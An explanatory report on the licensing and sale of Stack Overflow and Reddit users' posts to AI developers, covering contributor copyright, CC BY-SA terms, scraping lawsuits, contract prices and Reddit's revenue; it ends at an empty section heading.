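# The sale of volunteer question-and-answer content to AI developers, and what contributors can do about it

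## How sites built on free answers came to sell them

On a question-and-answer site, volunteers answer other people's questions in public and readers vote on the answers. The best-known one for programmers is Stack Overflow, which by June 2025 had over 29 million registered users, 24 million questions and 36 million answers. It belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of similar sites on other subjects, all run by one company. The contributors, who write, edit and moderate, work without pay.

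Volunteers' answers have become valuable to AI developers, the companies that train language models or build products on them, and some of the sites' owners now sell access to those answers. Stack Overflow and Reddit both have contracts with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The volunteers are not parties to those contracts. Their options depend partly on the terms they accepted when they posted, and partly on how the sites and the models work.

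### How a question-and-answer site works

Someone posts a question, other people propose answers, and readers vote each answer up or down. On Stack Overflow the answers appear in order of votes, so a good late answer can overtake a poor early one, and the asker can mark one of them as accepted. Anyone can read the site without an account. Stack Overflow's co-founder Joel Spolsky compared each question to a Wikipedia article about one extremely narrow problem in *Stack Overflow Launches* (Joel on Software, 2008). He wrote that each question should exist only once and that users should redirect duplicates to the original.

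Editing distinguishes Stack Overflow from an ordinary forum. In an invented example from Spolsky's launch post, Fred asks how to stop a program from overwriting some data. Kathy answers that this does not normally happen, and asks whether Fred is also enlarging something else. On a forum Fred would reply underneath, but on Stack Overflow he should add the missing detail to his question, and Kathy should then rewrite her answer to fit. This replaces the conversation with one clear problem and one solution. Other people who have earned some standing on the site can also correct spelling, repair faulty code or update outdated advice, so an answer under one person's name may contain the work of several.

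That standing is a number called reputation. On Stack Overflow's published scale, an upvote on a question or an answer earns its author 10 points, an accepted answer earns 15, and a suggested edit that passes review earns 2. A user can earn at most 200 points a day from votes and edits combined. Points unlock powers, such as editing without review or voting to close a question that is too broad or a matter of opinion, so users do much of the policing themselves. Users also elect the moderators above them, who are volunteers too. A candidate for moderator on Stack Overflow needs at least 3,000 points.

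In August 2012, Stack Overflow had 1.3 million registered users. Of these, 443,000 had answered at least one question, and only about 6,000 had a reputation above 5,000. Far more people read the site than answer questions on it. Spolsky wrote in *The Stack Overflow Age* (Joel on Software, 2018) that the site had about a thousand visitors for every person who asked a question, and that the founders had designed it for those visitors.

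The founders wanted answering to feel like a game, with reputation as the score, and Spolsky also mentions the pleasure of "showing off how smart they were helping other developers". A strong record might also help someone find work, since Stack Exchange profiles ranked high in web searches and the company ran a job board for recruiters from 2011. But these explanations of why people answer for free come largely from the people who designed the incentives, who would naturally see incentives at work. Many contributors probably answer because the site once helped them and they want to return the favour, or because they like explaining things.

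### Stack Overflow from its founding to its sale

The founders wanted to avoid the example of Experts Exchange, one of the largest forums for programming questions in the early 2000s. By Spolsky's account, it went bankrupt in 2001, and new owners revived it by charging people to read the answers, about $250 a year as he recalls. Because Google lists only pages that its software can read, the owners showed that software the full text and showed human visitors a scrambled version with a request for payment. They also gave free membership to anyone who answered enough questions. Spolsky thought this attracted the people who most wanted a free membership, who were seldom the best programmers, and that the answers got worse. His account is a competitor's recollection, without figures to support it.

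Jeff Atwood, the other founder, announced the project in April 2008 in the Coding Horror post *Introducing Stackoverflow.com*, describing it as "sort of like the anti-experts-exchange" crossed with Wikipedia and Reddit's programming forum. He wanted to get good information out of old forums, online help pages and books that nobody bought any more. He and two other programmers built the site over the summer, tested it with a few hundred developers for five weeks, and opened it to everyone on 15 September.

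Job advertisements were meant to pay for the site. Spolsky had earlier added a job board to a personal blog, sold about $90,000 of listings in the first month, and thought the same income could support a free site. The launch post said that the site cost practically nothing to run and that "we plan to keep it free and open to the public forever". This promise to readers did not address whether the company might one day charge other businesses for the same text in bulk, a question that hardly arose in 2008.

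The company grew more than its founders had expected. It raised $6 million in 2010 and another $12 million in 2011, and by 2018 it had 250 employees and was profitable. In June 2021 Prosus, a Dutch-based technology investor, announced that it would buy the company for about $1.8 billion (Prosus, 2021). Spolsky, by then chairman and no longer involved from day to day, assured readers in Joel on Software's *Kinda a big announcement* (2021) that Stack Overflow would keep operating independently under "the exact same business practices". He named two future lines of business, neither of which involved selling the public answers: a product that helped other firms promote themselves to developers, and Stack Overflow for Teams, a private version in which a firm's staff answer questions about their own code.

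The sale closed in August 2021. ChatGPT appeared fifteen months later and could often answer the kinds of questions that had brought programmers to the site. A website funded by advertising or job listings earns money when people visit, so it earns nothing from an answer delivered elsewhere, even one that draws on its own pages. The company's 2026 survey of developers, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), found that 64% of respondents visited less often for simple questions. The number of new questions has fallen much further.

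Stack Overflow explained its change of course in *The changing state of the Internet and related business models*. The company complained that AI developers trained on other people's writing "without respect or attribution for the original creator", and that chatbots and search summaries then hid where the knowledge had come from. It also said that companies hosting such knowledge had to decide how to keep making money. It offered a change of business strategy as the remedy for both the missing credit, which harms contributors, and the missing income, which harms the company. A contract that pays the company deals directly only with the missing income, though it can require the buyer to do something about credit.

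Reddit entered the same market as a collection of forums on every subject. Volunteers moderate the forums, readers vote on posts and comments, and many of the forums consist largely of questions and answers. Most of Reddit's revenue, which was $805 million in the second quarter of 2026, still comes from advertisers, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Yet when the company announced those results without a new contract for AI training data, its shares fell 21% in a day. Analysts were also worried about user growth, so the missing contract may not explain the whole fall, but investors had clearly come to count on Reddit selling its archive.

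Two former Facebook employees founded Quora in 2009. It is closer to Stack Overflow in form, with volunteers answering questions on any subject. By 2020 it had about 300 million visitors a month. In 2023 it entered the AI business itself with Poe, a service that gives users access to chatbots.

### What a language model does with an answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It calculates how likely each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training sets the billions of internal numbers used in this calculation. The training software has the model predict each next word in a passage of real writing, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual word more likely. AI developers repeat this over trillions of words.

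After training, only the numbers remain, with no list of sources and no record of which text changed which number. A model can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared many times in the training text, but without any label showing where they came from.

Almost any text helps with this, but question-and-answer pages are unusually suitable. A manual explains what a command does, while a Stack Overflow page starts with a problem, often including the faulty code and the error message, and then gives several ways to fix it. People describe their problems to chatbots in much the same way. The answers also contain knowledge that manuals leave out. The Stack quoted Patrick McFadin, who works on the Cassandra database, describing a typical answer: "The docs say do it this way, but here's what really works."

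The votes also give AI developers millions of free judgements of quality. A developer can discard answers with low scores, or train a model to tell better answers from worse ones by showing it pairs with different scores. When Meta trained its first LLaMA model in 2023, it used text from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites and sorted the answers to each question from highest score to lowest. Votes are only a rough guide to quality, since older answers have had more time to collect them and may be out of date, and Reddit users may just as easily vote for a joke. Still, having experts grade the same material would be very expensive.

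AI products also use such pages through retrieval, which happens after training, when somebody asks a question. The software searches for relevant pages and copies passages from them into the model's input alongside the question, and the model uses this input to write its reply. Retrieval does not change the model's internal numbers. Because the software keeps track of which pages it fetched, it can show the user a link and an author's name.

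Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot about an obscure error. A model working from training alone may give the right fix because it learned from dozens of posts about similar errors, but nobody can say which posts deserve the credit. With retrieval, the chatbot may find the one post that solves the problem and link to it, even if the author wrote it after the model's training ended. If the author deletes the post, retrieval from the live site will stop finding it, but the trained model won't change.

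The contracts cover both training and retrieval. When Stack Overflow announced its agreement with OpenAI on 6 May 2024, The Stack reported that OpenAI would use the site's content to improve its models and would also show it inside ChatGPT, with attribution. In an October 2026 company post quoted by Slashdot, Stack Overflow likewise says its content serves both to train models and to "strengthen retrieval systems". Retrieval appeals to the sites because, unlike training, it can send readers back to them. The Straits Times reported that Reddit's executives want chatbots that use its posts to name Reddit as the source and direct people to the site. A chatbot can do that reliably only if its system can identify which posts it is using.

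### Dates, November 2022 to the end of 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 5 December 2022: Stack Overflow temporarily bans answers that come from ChatGPT.
- 18 April 2023: Reddit announces charges for heavy use of its API, the interface through which software requests a site's content.
- 5 June 2023: Stack Exchange moderators begin a strike over the company's policy on AI-generated posts.
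- 12 June 2023: Thousands of Reddit forums close to the public in protest at the API charges.
- 2 August 2023: The Stack Exchange strike ends.
- 22 February 2024: Reddit and Google announce a data licensing deal, a contract under which an AI developer pays for access to a site's content.
- 29 February 2024: Stack Overflow and Google announce a partnership.
- 21 March 2024: Reddit's shares begin trading on the stock exchange.
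- 6 May 2024: Stack Overflow and OpenAI announce their agreement.
- 16 May 2024: Reddit and OpenAI announce theirs.
- July 2024: Stack Exchange announces new conditions for its data dump, the downloadable file of all its public posts.
- 4 June 2025: Reddit sues the AI developer Anthropic over scraping, the automatic copying of a site's pages.
- September 2025: Bloomberg reports that Reddit is exploring a new deal with Google.
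- 22 October 2025: Reddit sues the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping firms.
- June 2026: Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs look up and contribute solutions, enters public beta, as reported in Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026).
- 30 July 2026: Reddit reports its quarterly results without a new data licensing deal.
- 29 October 2026: Reddit says it will move towards requiring a login, though its homepage will stay open, according to Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.
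- 29 October 2026: Stack Overflow publishes a post rejecting predictions of its demise.
- Last quarter of 2026: Reddit plans its first login tests, partly to stop AI scraping, according to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*; they start outside the United States, adds Bell (2026), in *Reddit will force users to log in as AI is killing search*.

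## What contributors gave away and what they kept

Contributors own the posts they write. They give the public one license and the company another, and they can't revoke either. The company also controls the servers, which gives it power over the posts even though it doesn't own them. After Stack Overflow announced its agreement with OpenAI, Plagiarism Today's *Is Your Community Selling You Out to AI?* (2024) repeated a press report's incorrect claim that "Stack Overflow owns user posts". Spolsky had made a different mistake in Joel on Software's *Stack Exchange 2.0* (2010), where he promised that the content of new sites would be "publically owned".

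### Ownership, permission and access

Copyright is the right to decide who may copy, adapt or publish a piece of writing or code. It arises automatically when someone writes something original, and it belongs to the writer unless they sign it away. It covers the wording but not the idea, so anyone who learns from an answer that a certain setting stops a crash may use the setting and explain it to others in new words. A one-line command may be too short to have any copyright.

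A licence is the owner's permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. The owner can give it to one person, a company or everybody, and can attach conditions. Giving a licence doesn't transfer ownership.

A company that runs a website can control access to its pages without owning the copyright in them. It can demand a login, limit how many pages a program may request, or block a visitor. Someone may therefore have permission to copy an answer but no right to use a program to collect it. Stack Exchange links access to the content licence in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids automated gathering of content "for any use that violates" its terms and counts the licence among those terms. Scraping answers for a use that breaches the licence therefore breaks an access rule as well.

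American courts have had to separate these notions because companies keep trying to stop others from scraping posts that the companies don't own. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, a firm that scrapes websites and sells the results, and a judge dismissed the claims in May 2024. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge observed that X owned its technology but its users owned the posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence. Such a licence doesn't give its holder the right under copyright law to exclude others, so X had tried to do so with a ban on scraping in its terms of service. The judge held that federal copyright law overrode that attempt. Otherwise, according to another law firm, Skadden (2024), X would have had more control over the posts than the Copyright Act gives it, and could even have prevented fair use, the copying that American law allows without permission.

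Reddit has had more success by suing over access. It accuses Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, of breaking its user agreement and burdening its servers, among other things. Anthropic replied that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a California court. Thompson found that the claims went beyond copying because they concerned how and why Anthropic gained access, the load on Reddit's servers and Reddit's privacy promises to its users. The order settles only which court hears the case, but that could affect the outcome a good deal, since fair use is a defence to a copyright claim but not to a breach of contract claim.

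A different court considered the ownership question directly in Reddit's case against Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool. Reddit alleges that they got past Google's defences against bots to take snippets of its users' posts from search results. SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, responded, as quoted in The Salem News, "Reddit doesn't own it. The people who wrote it own it." Khaleghy has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right about who owns the posts.

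The court did not dismiss all of Reddit's case against SerpApi. Reddit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted material and lets anyone injured by this sue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes how the court rejected the argument that only copyright owners can bring such a claim. The court also accepted that a lock can stop robots while letting people read freely, and compared it to a door that recognises the faces of a home's residents. It dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition as copyright claims under other names, although Thompson had found that claims with the same labels went beyond copyright. One likely reason for the difference is that the snippets came from Google's pages, so the case did not depend on Reddit's user agreement or its servers.

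These rulings are early and not entirely consistent, but they suggest that a company may be able to charge AI developers for access to answers it doesn't own.

### What the public may do with a Stack Exchange post

Jon Ericson, a former Stack Overflow employee, recalls in *The data dump diversion* (2023) that the company chose a Creative Commons licence before it had a site. The licence, CC BY-SA, lets people copy the material "in any medium or format" and build on it "for any purpose, even commercially" (quoted in DevClass). "BY" requires credit to the author, and "SA", for "share alike", requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to offer it under the same terms.

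So a publisher may print and sell a book of Stack Overflow answers without asking anyone. The publisher has to name the authors and must not forbid buyers to copy the answers. Other people may also copy any improvements the publisher makes to them. The company that runs Stack Overflow can use the posts on the same conditions as everyone else.

CC BY-SA doesn't prevent anyone from charging for the answers, although Atwood once assured contributors that it would stop the company from putting them behind a paywall. The licence does make charging less profitable, because a single customer could lawfully republish everything for free.

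Share-alike suits an encyclopedia better than a programming site. A programmer who pastes a long function from an answer into a commercial product may be publishing an adaptation, and the employer may then have to offer that part of the product on the same terms. The company once considered putting code under the MIT License, a much looser licence popular with programmers, but according to Ericson the plan did not go ahead. Code in answers is still under CC BY-SA.

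The arrangement doesn't cover material that a contributor only links to. One contributor had written a small program for an answer, put it on another site under a different licence and linked to it. In a reply preserved in *Does linked content count as subscriber content under the TOS*, the company said that its terms cover text shared on its own sites and that it claims no licence over work posted elsewhere.

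### What the company may do with it

Contributors give the second permission, the platform licence, when they accept the company's terms of service. In the April 2023 wording, a contributor's posts are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow" under CC BY-SA 4.0, on a "worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive basis". In the same sentence, the contributor also grants the company a perpetual right to "access, use, process, copy, distribute, export, display and to commercially exploit" the posts.

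The clause therefore expressly covers commercial use. It also lets the company keep content "subsequently removed by you". Contributors accept that they can't revoke the company's permission "to allow others to have derivative rights" to publish and use the posts. This has much the same effect as letting the company sublicense them, meaning pass its own permission on to somebody else, although the clause doesn't use the word "sublicense".

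"Irrevocable" means that contributors cannot withdraw the permission because they have changed their minds about AI or the company. They can't end it by leaving either, because the licensing section survives the end of the agreement, according to the text recorded in *Defend, indemnify, hold harmless; survives termination* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), a note for Terms of Service; Didn't Read, which annotates websites' terms. The public licence is also irrevocable, but only for people who keep to its conditions. Someone who republishes an answer without credit loses the permission and may be infringing the author's copyright.

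Because the licence is non-exclusive, the author of an answer can still publish the same text elsewhere, or give or sell it to anyone else. The company doesn't own the copyright in contributors' answers, so it can't use copyright to stop a rival from copying them, as X found when it sued Bright Data.

Contributors disagree about whether the long sentence contains one licence or two. Some think the opening reference to Creative Commons governs the whole sentence. On that reading, the second half only confirms that the company may keep using a post after its author removes it, and the company must credit authors, as everyone else must. They can point out that the right to exploit posts comes with a list of fairly modest purposes, such as maintaining the site, answering police requests and dealing with security problems, and that the clause ends with a reminder that public content must have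 "appropriate attribution".

Others think the company alone holds a second, much looser licence. A volunteer moderator called rene told an angry contributor, in comments preserved in *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI* (2024), that the content is "dual licensed" and that the company's own licence "doesn't require attribution". If so, the company could pass answers to an AI developer without the conditions that bind the public, and any duty to give credit would depend on the two companies' agreement.

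The two-licence reading seems stronger. The first half of the sentence already gives the company an irrevocable right to use the posts under CC BY-SA, including commercially, so the second half would add almost nothing on the other reading. The list of purposes is also less restrictive than it looks, because the drafters introduced it with "for example (without limitation)". Employees took part in the contributors' discussion in April 2023 and did not correct the theory, but staff are seldom free to interpret their employer's contracts in public. As far as Ericson could tell that year, no court had tested any of these arrangements.

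Contributors who compared archived copies of the terms found that the company had long held its own licence to posts, but that before 2018 it could use them and let others use them "in order to provide the Services". The 2018 rewrite added the broad right to exploit posts commercially. Selling an archive to an AI developer is hard to describe as providing a question-and-answer service, so someone who posted from 2009 to 2015 and then left has a reasonable argument that the company never got permission to sell their posts. The argument is weaker for people who kept using the site under the new terms. It also concerns only the platform licence, so the company could still pass on the same posts under CC BY-SA, with that licence's conditions attached.

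### The 2019 dispute over old posts

The oldest Stack Exchange posts are under version 2.5 of the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, later ones are under 3.0, and the newest are under 4.0. The differences are mostly technical. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023) lists the benefits of 4.0, including more practical rules for giving credit, a grace period for correcting mistakes in reusing a work, and better treatment of rights outside copyright, such as those in databases.

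Contributors objected to how the company introduced version 4.0, though few objected to the licence itself. On 5 September 2019 an employee announced that, "effective today", all content on the network would be available under 4.0, including millions of posts whose authors had licensed them under 2.5 or 3.0. Contributors answered that they still owned those posts and that only the owner can offer a work on new terms. If the company could replace one licence with another by announcement, nothing obvious would stop it from choosing a less generous one next time. Some replied that the platform licence was broad enough to allow the change, but the objectors found nothing in that clause about relicensing.

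To make matters worse, the company's terms had linked to version 4.0 since May 2018, but the footer of every page still named 3.0 until the day of the announcement. For sixteen months, contributors had therefore been accepting a different version from the one shown on the page.

In March 2020 the company gave way, and Yaakov Ellis, a staff member, published rules under which each post keeps the licence version in force when it was published. Every edit creates a new version of the post, under the licence in force on the day of the edit. The company changed its page footers and began to include each post's licence in its API data. Some contributors remained dissatisfied, and one remarked that a changed link in the terms had not been a very obvious way to announce a new licence.

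Ellis's rule on edits has a sound legal basis, because anyone who adapts a work under version 3.0 may release the adaptation under a later version. But it also means that an author no longer controls all of an edited post. A commenter in *Timeline for An Update On Creative Commons Licensing* warned authors who wanted to move their old answers to 4.0 that if other people have edited an answer, "they also have rights".

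### What other sites ask for

Reddit's users also keep their copyright, but they give the company more rights and the public fewer. *AI affecting Stack Overflow and Reddit*, a forum discussion, quotes the user agreement, which describes the company's licence as "perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". One participant explains "sublicensable" with the example of a photo agency, which can pass on full use of a picture or sell a narrower permission that covers only AI training. Reddit has no public licence like CC BY-SA, so someone who wants to republish a long Reddit answer generally has to ask its author.

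This permission is much older than the market for training data. More than ten years ago, The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content* reported that Reddit had rewritten its agreement to make it easier to read. The new text also gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable and "unrestricted" licence. Reddit has since added a sentence on "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models", quoted in Dr_Jeff's *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training* (2026). Reddit introduces that sentence with "for example", presenting AI training as something users had already allowed. Stack Overflow's April 2023 clause does not mention AI.

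Contributors to Codidact, a non-profit network that former Stack Exchange moderators helped to found, keep their copyright and choose a licence for each post. *Please amend the terms of service to allow other licenses* quotes the relevant clause, which begins "You own the copyright to your content". By contrast, College Confidential, a forum about university admissions, "owns all content straight up", according to Ericson, who was working there in 2023.

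| Site | Who owns a post | What a stranger may do with it | What the company or host may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Its authors | Reuse it under CC BY-SA | Reuse it under CC BY-SA; exploit it commercially under the platform licence |
| Reddit | Its author | Read it, and ask the author before republishing it | Use it, sublicense it and train AI models on it |
| Wikipedia | Its authors | Reuse it under CC BY-SA | Reuse it under CC BY-SA |
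| Codidact | Its authors | Reuse it under the licence the author picked | Reuse it under the licence the author picked |
| College Confidential | The company, according to Ericson | Whatever the company permits | Whatever an owner may do |

Quora's privacy settings include the option "Allow large language models to be trained on your content", according to PUPUWEB's advice page *Worried About Quora Using Your Data?* The same page reports that Quora says it does not currently use answers this way. The setting is useful, but it works only if Quora keeps its promise to respect it, and it does not stop scrapers.

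### Who may use an edited answer

Suppose Marta posts an answer on Stack Overflow in 2012, with an explanation and twenty lines of code. Ivan corrects two spelling mistakes in 2015. In 2021 Leila adds a paragraph and a new version of the code, because the old one no longer works. Under Ellis's rules, Marta's original and Ivan's revision are under CC BY-SA 3.0, and Leila's, which readers now see, is under CC BY-SA 4.0. The site shows the licence for each version in the post's history.

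Marta owns the copyright in what she wrote, so she can put her 2012 text on a blog, sell it to a magazine or let a friend use it without credit, all without anyone's permission. The current version also contains Leila's work, so to republish it Marta needs the public licence, like anyone else, and has to credit Leila. She also can't cancel the permissions she gave in 2012.

Leila owns her paragraph and her code, and can reuse them as freely as Marta can reuse the original. She relies on the public licence to reuse the rest of the answer. Ivan probably owns nothing, since correcting a spelling mistake involves no original expression. He may still republish the answer under the public licence.

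The company may display the answer, copy it and make money from it. It can rely on the broad platform licence of 2018 and later for Leila's part, and on the narrower licence of 2012 for Marta's, plus whatever Marta agreed to if she kept using the site after the terms changed. In *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI*, two contributors argued over almost exactly this case. One asked whether an edit moves a whole post to the newest licence. Travis J replied that changing one character at the end of a long post could not put all of it under the newest terms. Both have a point, because they were talking about different permissions. Ellis's rule determines which public licence applies to each version, but Leila can't accept new terms of service on Marta's behalf.

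A stranger may copy any of the three versions, translate it, or print it on merchandise and sell it, under the version of the CC BY-SA license attached to that text. A stranger who uses the current text must credit Marta and Leila and offer any adaptation under the same terms. If the stranger uses a bot to collect the answer, the company's access rules also apply.

An AI developer can copy the answer under CC BY-SA, as any stranger can, though lawyers disagree about whether the licence's conditions apply to a model trained on it. It can decide that training is fair use and needs no licence, in which case its main concern is how it obtained the text. Or it can sign a contract with the company, which gives it access to the text and, if the two-licence reading is right, permission to use the answer without the conditions of CC BY-SA. The company can't grant broader permission than it holds,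 and its permission for Marta's twenty lines from 2012 may not be broad enough to cover this use.

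## What AI developers pay for

Google and OpenAI pay for contracts that bring them new posts as people write them, in a form that software can use directly, and that make a lawsuit less likely. AI developers can evidently get the text without a contract. Stack Overflow is free to read, and its CC BY-SA licence lets them copy its answers for profit. Reddit's posts carry no such licence, but most are open to any visitor. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that, by one analytics firm's count, Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site between August 2024 and June 2025, although Perplexity had no agreement with Reddit.

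### What a contract adds to the text

Suppose a new version of a popular programming tool breaks a lot of old code. Somebody asks about the resulting error on Stack Overflow, and within days the question has a highly voted answer. Neither a model's training data nor a copy of the site will include that answer if it was collected before the release, so a chatbot can help only if it can look the answer up. OpenAI's contract with Reddit meets this need by giving OpenAI "real-time, structured, and unique content" through Reddit's API. OpenAI (2024) expected this access to be useful "especially on recent topics".

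A developer needs to buy an archive only once but has to keep paying for new posts. This may be why the reported prices for Reddit's content are annual.

The API also saves work. A scraper has to separate each answer from the page's menus and advertisements and work out which number is the score, and it may stop working whenever the site changes its design. An API can deliver the answer's text, author, date and score in labelled fields. Votes keep arriving for years, so anyone who uses scores to pick out good answers has to collect them repeatedly, which is much easier with an API. Stack Exchange's API data also includes each post's licence, which helps developers give proper credit.

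Collecting Reddit posts in bulk without permission has become difficult. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against SerpApi and Perplexity describes the site's defences: limits on how many requests one account or internet address can make, puzzles that check whether a visitor is human, and software that looks for unusual traffic. Reddit permits bulk automated access only through its API. API users must get approval in advance and identify their software, and they need a separate agreement to use posts commercially or train a model on them.

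Some companies sell ways to get around such defences. SerpApi has advertised that it can run more than 100,000 searches an hour, and Khaleghy has described "creating fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses", according to the same complaint. SerpApi charges for this service, which can fail whenever the defences improve because it depends on disguise. An AI developer deciding whether to sign a contract therefore has to compare its price with the cost of scraping, including interruptions and legal fees.

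Showing posts to users is legally riskier than training a model on them. A trained model usually produces new wording, so its developer can reasonably argue that it hasn't republished anyone's post. A chatbot that looks up a Reddit comment and displays four sentences of it has plainly copied them. The court in the SerpApi case found it plausible that at least some of the excerpts in Google's search results were original enough for copyright. Loeb & Loeb explain that the rule against copyright in short phrases covers names and slogans of up to about four words, and the excerpts ran to several sentences. OpenAI's contracts with Reddit and Stack Overflow both provide for showing their content in ChatGPT.

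On Stack Exchange, the public licence already allows this kind of display with credit, so developers have less reason to pay. They may still pay to avoid a dispute over whether share-alike applies to a model. If the company holds a second, looser licence, a contract can give them permission without the conditions of CC BY-SA. They also get the company's help. According to Stack Overflow (2024), its agreement with OpenAI mentions "enhanced content and feedback" from the community and joint work on the performance of OpenAI's models.

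Even if the developer has a contract with the company, an author whose permission was too narrow to cover the sale could still object to it. But an individual author has little money at stake and would need to show that the developer used a particular post, while the company has a large legal budget and records of who visited its servers.

### The contracts and their reported prices

Reddit and Google announced their agreement on 22 February 2024, the day Reddit filed to go public. Google got automated access to Reddit's content for use in its products. 404 Media, citing Reuters, put the price at $60 million a year. OpenAI's agreement with Reddit followed in May, and CJR gives an estimate of around $70 million a year. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a price.

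OpenAI also agreed to become an advertising partner of Reddit, and Reddit planned to add features for its users and moderators that would run on OpenAI's models. The estimate of $70 million may therefore not include everything the companies exchanged. OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that its chief executive, Sam Altman, owned shares in Reddit, and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it.

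The contracts limit what buyers can do. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said the company doesn't want anyone to use its data to identify users, target them with ads or replace Reddit, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs 'Would Not Exist' Without Reddit Data*. *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026), in the newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that the contracts also require partners to delete posts that users have removed from Reddit, but this requirement doesn't bind scrapers who have signed no contract.

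Huffman, whose company sells the data, claimed in the same interview that language models "would not exist as we know them" without Reddit and compared its posts to oil. Reddit has probably been one of the largest sources of conversational text for AI developers, but they also train on books, code, news and the rest of the web, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much worse their models would be without Reddit. Huffman's policy is that "commercial use of our data requires commercial terms," though he says researchers and universities still get free access.

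Stack Overflow sells access to its content through a product called OverflowAPI, which OpenAI uses under an agreement the two companies made in May 2024. In return, Stack Overflow could use OpenAI's models in its own AI features. The companies announced no price and no payment to contributors, but promised that Stack Overflow would reinvest in features for the community. Stack Overflow's partnership with Google, announced in February 2024, also has no published price. Stack Overflow has since begun to serve AI programs directly through Stack Overflow for Agents.

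### How much of Reddit's income this is

By the time of its 2024 stock-market filing, Reddit had signed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, 404 Media reports. That figure comes from the filing, so it is firmer than the press estimates. At $60 million a year, Google's contract would account for $120 million to $180 million of it. The total excludes OpenAI's contract, which came later.

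Reddit divides its revenue into advertising and "other", which includes data licensing. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $847 million of the $895 million total, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. "Other" revenue was the remaining $48 million, about 5%. The figures for earlier quarters come from Reddit (2025) and eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*.

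| Quarter | Total revenue | Advertising | Other | Other as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $585 million | $549 million | $36 million | 6.2% |
| April to June 2026 | $805 million | $762 million | $43 million | 5.3% |
| July to September 2026 | $895 million | $847 million | $48 million | 5.4% |

The press estimates fit these figures fairly well. Contracts worth $60 million and $70 million a year would bring in about $32 million a quarter, which is most of the "other" revenue in 2025. The estimates don't explain why that revenue grew by a third over the following year, when Reddit announced no further deals with AI developers. Reddit may have signed smaller contracts without announcing them, the payments may rise over time, or the growth may have nothing to do with AI.

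Selling data brings in about 5% of Reddit's revenue, far less than advertising, and that share has shrunk slightly because advertising has grown faster. It probably matters somewhat more to profits, because supplying posts to another customer costs little once the API exists, though suing companies that don't pay is expensive. Investors also value the contracts for the revenue they might bring later, which is how such a small business could help cut the company's value by a fifth in a day.

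### Renewing the Google deal

Google is Reddit's customer and also one of its main sources of visitors, so the two companies are negotiating over more than a fee. CJR reports that Reddit's readership grew from 132 million visitors in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024, after Google changed its rankings to favour forums. When Google's AI answers a question on the search page, fewer people need to click through to Reddit, even if the answer draws on Reddit's posts.

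By autumn 2025 Reddit wanted a different kind of contract. It proposed that Google encourage its users to join Reddit's forums and write posts that Google could later train on. Its executives also floated a price that would rise as Reddit became more important to AI answers. A flat annual fee stays the same however often a chatbot draws on Reddit, so a company that expects heavier use has good reason to prefer a price that rises with it. Only retrieval leaves a record of such use, so the price would presumably depend on citations.

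In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit was considering whether to stop Google from training on its posts altogether. Reddit's shares fell about 9% over three days, according to eMarketer's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*. Reddit said only that, as any business should, it was doing what was best for itself in the negotiations. The leak may have been a bargaining tactic, but the complaint about lost visitors is serious enough that Reuters and Politico were considering similar restrictions.

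Reddit announced no new contract with its results at the end of July. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Bloomberg, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that the company was "talking to our partners". Huffman described data licensing as a growing market that went beyond Google and OpenAI, but wouldn't comment on the state of any agreement.

Reddit's position has since become more difficult. Visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average in October, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026), and the company warned that its daily audience could shrink by more than a tenth before the end of the year. Huffman mainly suspects Google's AI features, and said that AI Mode, one of them, "does not drive traffic, not for us and not to anybody". He also mentioned lower rankings for machine-translated pages. Reddit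 has not published an estimate of how much each cause contributed.

Visitors matter so much in these talks because, by a rough calculation, losing a tenth of the casual ones could cost Reddit about as much as losing its contract with Google. People who log in or use Reddit's app account for more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. If the same share applies to advertising, everyone else brings in at most about $170 million a quarter, so a tenth of them bring in up to about $17 million. Google's reported fee is $15 million a quarter. The decline in visitors has also reached people who log in.

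In its 2024 filing, Reddit spread its licensing income over two to three years. If that range covers the Google contract, the contract would expire by early 2027 unless the companies have extended it. Reddit could refuse to renew, but it would lose the fee, and the visitors still might not return. Google would lose its supply of new posts if it refused, while OpenAI kept its own.

### How Reddit sues over posts it doesn't own

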